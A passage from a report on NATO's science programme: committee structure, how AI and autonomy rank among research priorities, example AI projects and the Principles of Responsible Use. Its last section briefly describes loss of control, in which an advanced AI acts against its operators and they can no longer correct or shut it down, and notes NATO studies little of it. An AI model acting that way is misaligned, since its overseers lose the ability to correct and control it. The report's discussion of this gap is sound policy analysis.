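| Technology and Science Incubation | Already existed | 7 |
| Modelling and Simulation | NATO Modelling and Simulation Group | 6 |
| Non-Kinetic Effects | Systems Concepts and Integration | 5 |
| Kinetic Effects | Applied Vehicle Technology | 2 |

The main change is the addition of two committees on effects, one for "kinetic" effects, meaning those of physical force, and one for "non-kinetic" effects. The kinetic committee lists two activities, one on urgent strikes and one on pollution from munitions. The non-kinetic committee's activities cover electronic warfare, decoys and other ways of defeating an enemy's sensors. These subjects used to fall under vehicles or general systems research, so officers should now find work on jamming more easily. This match between old and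 new committees is inferred from new proposals, and the STO may have divided the older activities differently.

Official sources give different numbers of committees. NATO STO's *Vacancy notification Staff Officer Capability Coordination Group (Air)* (2026), which closed on 7 August, refers to eight, while the Czech coordinator named nine on 19 August. Nine is almost certainly right. Tampere Universities' *NATO STO 2026 Challenges Universities to Rethink Their Role*, a blog post written with the help of Microsoft Copilot, also gives nine in its summary of the STO's 2026 programme report. The job advertisement probably reused an older description, because there were eight committees after Technology and Science Incubation was added and before the reorganisation.

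### The price of consensus

The case for this design is that it costs little and encourages commitment. A small office supports hundreds of activities, and governments that must pay their own scientists have a reason to join only the work they want. Public independent evaluations are hard to find. The favourable judgements come from the Board, the support office and Britain, all of which take part in the programme.

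The programme does not study a topic unless at least four nations agree to staff it, however high the topic ranks among the S&T Priorities. Outsiders cannot tell how often topics fail this way, because the STO's public lists include only proposals that found support. A topic may be missing from the lists because too few nations volunteered, because governments prefer to study it at home, or because nobody has proposed it yet.

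NATO can also start research without four nations volunteering, by paying its research centre in La Spezia to do the work. In 2024, the Chief Scientist's office and Allied Command Transformation funded work there on quantum communication, navigation and computing. But the centre specialises in maritime research, and the STO has no comparable centre for battlefield medicine or armoured vehicles.

The 2026 reforms address part of the problem. The Capability Coordination Groups should help topics that lacked only an advocate enter the programme. But there is no public sign that NATO has changed the four-nation rule or given the groups money for research, so a topic will still go unstudied if governments have read the proposal and prefer to use their scientists elsewhere.

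## How high do AI and autonomy rank?

A public ranking of NATO's research priorities is hard to find. The ten priority areas and the emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs) are listed without weights, so outsiders have to infer how high AI and autonomy rank from official lists and from the number and topics of research activities. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without step-by-step human direction. On this evidence, AI ranks near the top and accounts for a growing share of new work. Autonomy was a stated priority earlier, but its share of new work has changed little since 2024.

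### The official lists

The S&T Priorities of 2017 include autonomy among their ten areas, but not AI. Most AI research fits under two other areas, "data collection and processing" and "information analysis and decision support". The Board may still have considered AI important, since researchers in nearly all ten areas can use it. The EDT list included both from the start.

The STO's own documents are inconsistent on how high AI and autonomy rank. In the preface to NATO STO's programme for 2024, the director of the support office named ten fields of critical importance to NATO's forces, including AI but not autonomy. Yet in the same document, the human factors panel listed teamwork between people and autonomous machines among its four main interests, and the vehicle panel wanted to develop autonomous vehicles for every domain. For 2026, the blog post from Tampere Universities lists eight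 priority areas, with AI and data analytics first and autonomous systems sixth. The post is a second-hand summary, and nothing in it suggests that the order matters.

NATO's forecasts are clearer about AI. On 9 April 2025 the STO released its *Science & Technology Macro Trends Report 2025–2045*, which looks 20 years ahead. In its announcement of the report, NATO named six trends:

- evolving areas of competition;
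- the race for superiority in AI and quantum technology;
- a revolution in biotechnology;
- a divide over resources;
- fragmenting public trust;
- the integration of technologies and dependence on them.

The STO expects AI and quantum technology to be at the centre of competition between nations and to keep transforming industry, including defence. It does not list autonomy as a separate trend. This forecast does not necessarily reflect NATO's research priorities, because the alliance could expect a technology to be decisive and still leave most of the research to companies.

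Unlike quantum technology and biotechnology, AI and autonomy do not have a research committee largely to themselves. This probably reflects their maturity more than their importance, since most committees already use AI in some form.

Autonomy ranks highest in research that customers pay for. NATO STO's *Highlights* for 2024 lists six fields of work at the undersea research centre in La Spezia, and three involve autonomous or uncrewed craft: hunting submarines, dealing with naval mines, and developing technology for uncrewed vessels. Because customers pay for this work, it is better evidence of demand than a list of interests.

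### Counting the programme of 2021

In its programme for 2021, NATO STO linked 44 per cent of its ongoing activities to at least one of NATO's emerging and disruptive technologies. Readers can check this figure against the programme's tables, which list the activities for each of eight technologies (the original seven plus novel materials). The tables have 229 entries, but many activities appear more than once. Counting each activity once gives 151, or 44 per cent of the 345 activities and Exploratory Teams then in the programme.

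| Technology | Entries in 2021 | An entry with no obvious link in its title |
|---|---|---|
| Big data | 60 | Good practice in survey research |
| Artificial intelligence | 54 | Heart disease risk in aircrew |
| Autonomy | 49 | Infrared countermeasures |
| Novel materials | 20 | Synthetic fuels for land vehicles |
| Space | 19 | Games for teaching cyber defence |
| Biotechnology | 14 | Augmented reality in land vehicles |
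| Hypersonics | 8 | Wargaming in heavily defended areas |
| Quantum technology | 5 | Flight tests of aircraft stability |

AI and autonomy rank second and third, behind big data and far ahead of the rest. Together, their tables list 83 activities, about a quarter of the programme. The tables have 103 entries because 20 activities appear in both. But more than half of the AI entries are also in the big data table, and one study of how technology could change future operations appears in all eight tables.

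The STO also tagged activities broadly. Only ten of the 54 AI titles mention AI, and another seven mention machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from data. Of the 49 autonomy titles, nine contain the word "autonomy" or "autonomous". Four others concern infrared countermeasures, which protect aircraft and ships from heat-seeking missiles. Few readers would expect to find this work under autonomy, though the tag may have been applied because such missiles steer themselves.

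The tables also wrongly omit some activities. A symposium on AI, machine learning and big data, planned for October 2021, is missing from the AI table. The autonomy table omits a task group on how well unmanned systems could perform in "autonomous operations". Titles don't identify every AI activity either. A group on "cognitive radar", which adapts its signals to what it detects, clearly belongs with AI, but its title doesn't use the term. The real number of AI activities in 2021 was therefore probably well above 17 and well below 54.

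### New activities in 2024 and 2026

The STO's 2021 tags are now mainly of historical interest. The best public sources for recent work are the Czech lists of new activities from Vojenský technický ústav. The 2026 list has 97 titles, 13 of which mention AI. The autumn 2024 list has 119 titles, excluding one duplicate.

| Word in the title | Autumn 2024 (119 titles) | 2026 (97 titles) |
|---|---|---|
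| AI or artificial intelligence | 4 | 13 |
| Autonomy or autonomous | 5 | 5 |
| Quantum | 2 | 4 |
| Biotechnology | 0 | 4 |
| Space | 5 | 2 |
| Hypersonic | 2 | 2 |

The figures of 54 AI activities in 2021 and 13 in 2026 were counted differently, so they do not show that AI work declined. The 2021 figure is based on tags that the STO applied to its whole programme, including everything already running. The 2026 figure comes from a search of titles on a list of new or recently started activities that Czech experts may join, which leaves out most of that year's roughly 460 activities.

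Searching titles in both years gives a fairer comparison. At least 11 titles in the 2021 programme named AI, about 3 per cent, compared with 13 per cent of titles on the 2026 list. But the 2021 figure covers a whole programme and the 2026 figure covers only the newest part of one, so some of the difference may come from older projects with older titles.

The two Czech lists are more alike, and the share of titles mentioning AI rose from 3 to 13 per cent from one to the other. Part of this rise is due to timing. NATO STO's programme for 2024 listed 13 information panel activities due to start that year, six of them on AI or machine learning. None of those six is on the autumn list. A count in the spring of 2024 would probably have included more AI titles, making the later increase smaller.

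AI still leads the other EDTs by a wide margin on the 2026 list, but nine of the 13 AI titles belong to the committee for command, communications and cyber. Modelling has two, and sensing and systems analysis have one each. Judging by the titles, AI has become the main subject of one committee more than a subject that all nine share.

The number of titles mentioning autonomy stayed at five, although the list got shorter. This count misses several activities on "uncrewed" vehicles, such as the 2026 groups on launching drones from ships and on using ground robots against massed drones. Even with these included, there is no sign of growth like AI's.

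### What the groups do and find

The programme's AI research has changed as the technology has developed. In 2021 the groups studied machine learning for cyber defence, surveillance and recognising targets in radar images. By 2024 the programme had a task group on military uses of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In 2026 four titles mention generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps towards a goal. No title on the autumn 2024 list uses either term.

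One of the four is a task group on agentic generative AI for protecting coalition networks, due to start in March 2026. The idea predates the term "agentic", since a group on "intelligent, autonomous and trusted agents" for cyber defence was already running in 2021. The military task is much the same, although the new systems can do far more.

NATO STO's *Highlights* for 2024 describes three task groups that show what this research produces. The best known built ANTICIPE, a prototype that helps a commander make decisions. Commanders normally list the information they most need, and staff officers search incoming reports for it. ANTICIPE automates the search and processing across land, sea, air, space and cyber operations. It builds on a wargaming tool that assesses risks and critical factors.

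The group tried ANTICIPE in a NATO exercise based on Article 5, the alliance's commitment to collective defence. According to the STO, it was the first AI tool for assisted decision-making to be used in such an exercise. The researchers studied how much operators trusted the tool, how well they understood the situation, how they worked with the machine and how much mental effort they needed. The STO concluded that a tool of this kind can improve the handling of critical information and so speed up decisions. Its summary gives no figures for the gain in speed and does not report whether the decisions got better.

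Another group worked on electronic surveillance. A receiver on a ship or aircraft usually identifies a radar by comparing its signal with a database of known signals. Newer radars can change their frequency, timing and other features, so the comparison fails. The group had no suitable recordings of such radars, so it made two artificial datasets based on situations that NATO forces might face. It developed a range of AI programs that used the data to judge how threatening each transmitter was.

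The STO calls the programs' performance "promising". But the team tested them on signals it had generated itself, and a real enemy may behave in ways the team did not think of. The work continues in a new task group with the same title as the first, which Vojenský technický ústav listed as starting in September 2024.

The third group was called "Employing AI to Federate Sensors in Joint Settings". It studied how to divide sensors from different countries and services among a mission's tasks. The researchers simulated missions with several kinds of sensors, vehicles and communication links. One model chose the best allocation, others represented the sensors and how they fitted together, and the combined result showed whether the mission would meet its objectives. The group also proposed ideas for a common NATO standard on planning sensor use. As the STO describes it, most of the work is mathematical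 optimisation, which engineers used long before the current interest in AI. A project's title, like its tag, can therefore exaggerate the role of AI.

As part of its research on autonomy, the centre in La Spezia ran tests in the Gulf of Taranto in the autumn of 2024 of new sonars and magnetic sensors for finding submarines, mounted on fixed and moving autonomous platforms. In November it demonstrated a network of such sensors near Elba. The network adapts to sea conditions and the submarine's behaviour to improve the chance of detecting it and to keep track of it afterwards.

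### The Principles of Responsible Use

NATO adopted its Principles of Responsible Use with its first AI strategy in October 2021. There are six, and they apply to the AI applications that the allies and NATO develop or consider deploying:

- *Lawfulness*: the application complies with national and international law.
- *Responsibility and accountability*: people use judgement and care, and someone answers for the outcome.
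- *Explainability and traceability*: people can understand and review how the application works.
- *Reliability*: developers define what the application is for, and test it for safety, security and robustness.
- *Governability*: operators can detect unintended behaviour and take steps such as switching the system off.
- *Bias mitigation*: developers and users try to reduce unintended bias in the application and its data.

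NATO's 2025 research strategy makes promoting the principles an objective under *Safeguard and Protect*, the goal that covers research security. The strategy does not list the principles or explicitly connect them to AI. NATO has also written similar principles for biotechnology and human enhancement, so the objective may cover those too. The strategy gives no procedure for applying the principles to research, and it is hard to find a public rule that requires a committee to test proposals against them.

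Some of the research closely matches the principles anyway. Task group IST-169, "Robustness and Accountability in Machine Learning Systems", was already in the programme at the start of 2021. So was HFM-330, on "meaningful human control" of AI-based systems. The phrase means that people understand a system well enough, and have enough power over it, to be responsible for what it does. HFM-330 approached this through the design of the whole human-machine system, and was still in the programme in January 2024.

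Both groups predate the principles, so they cannot have started because of them. Any influence may have run from research to policy, as in one documented later case. In March 2024 the Chief Scientist gave NATO's Innovation Board a paper on designing AI-assisted technology around its human users, so that it is "responsible-by-design". According to NATO STO, the paper became part of the evidence for NATO's revised AI strategy.

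Coverage of the principles is uneven. A task group on explainable AI was due to start in May 2026, and an Exploratory Team on rules of engagement in AI-powered systems was due to follow in September. Rules of engagement define when a military may use force, so the team's work relates to lawfulness. But no title on either Czech list is about bias in AI systems.

### Safe and reliable AI

Of the 13 AI titles on the 2026 list from Vojenský technický ústav, about eight are mainly about using AI. They include cyber defence, simulation, retraining AI models close to the front line, and a tool to help find gaps in military capabilities and decide what to buy. The other five are about explaining, securing or governing AI:

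- explainable AI in defence and security;
- visual analytics for human-centred AI;
- AI vulnerabilities and lessons for trustworthy AI;
- frameworks for weighing the risks and opportunities of military AI;
- rules of engagement in AI-powered systems.

Two of the five autonomy titles also concern reliability. One team is to study how to certify that autonomous systems are fit for use, and a task group is to study how drones and ground robots can withstand and recover from attacks such as jamming. Altogether, seven of the 18 titles on AI and autonomy are about making the technology dependable. In 2021 the share was lower, at four of the 17 AI and machine-learning titles in the STO's table.

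These numbers are small and the division is rough. Visual analytics could count as a use of AI, and a group on agentic AI in coalition operations may spend much of its time on safety. Still, reliability is clearly a substantial part of the programme. This makes practical military sense, since a commander is unlikely to use a system that an enemy can fool or that the staff do not understand.

That reason also shapes which dangers the groups study. In 2024 the information panel planned a task group on defending machine-learning systems against deliberate attacks, and another task group and a symposium on AI security and assurance. This work deals with breakdowns, enemy manipulation and misuse by operators. Loss of control over advanced AI is a different problem, in which a capable system acts against its operators' intentions and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. This could happen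 even with a system that is well protected against enemy interference.

No title on the Czech lists of 2024 and 2026, or in the STO's AI and autonomy tables of 2021, mentions loss of control. The closest activities are the work on meaningful human control, the 2026 team on risk frameworks, and an Exploratory Team on "monitoring and control of responsible development" of military AI, which was due to start in March 2025. Any of them could take up the problem, as could the groups on agentic AI, since people obviously need to be able to stop such systems. Some may already be studying it, because titles don't show everything an activity covers and part of the programme is unpublished. But a government that wanted the STO to study loss of control would probably have to propose a dedicated activity and find three other nations to join.
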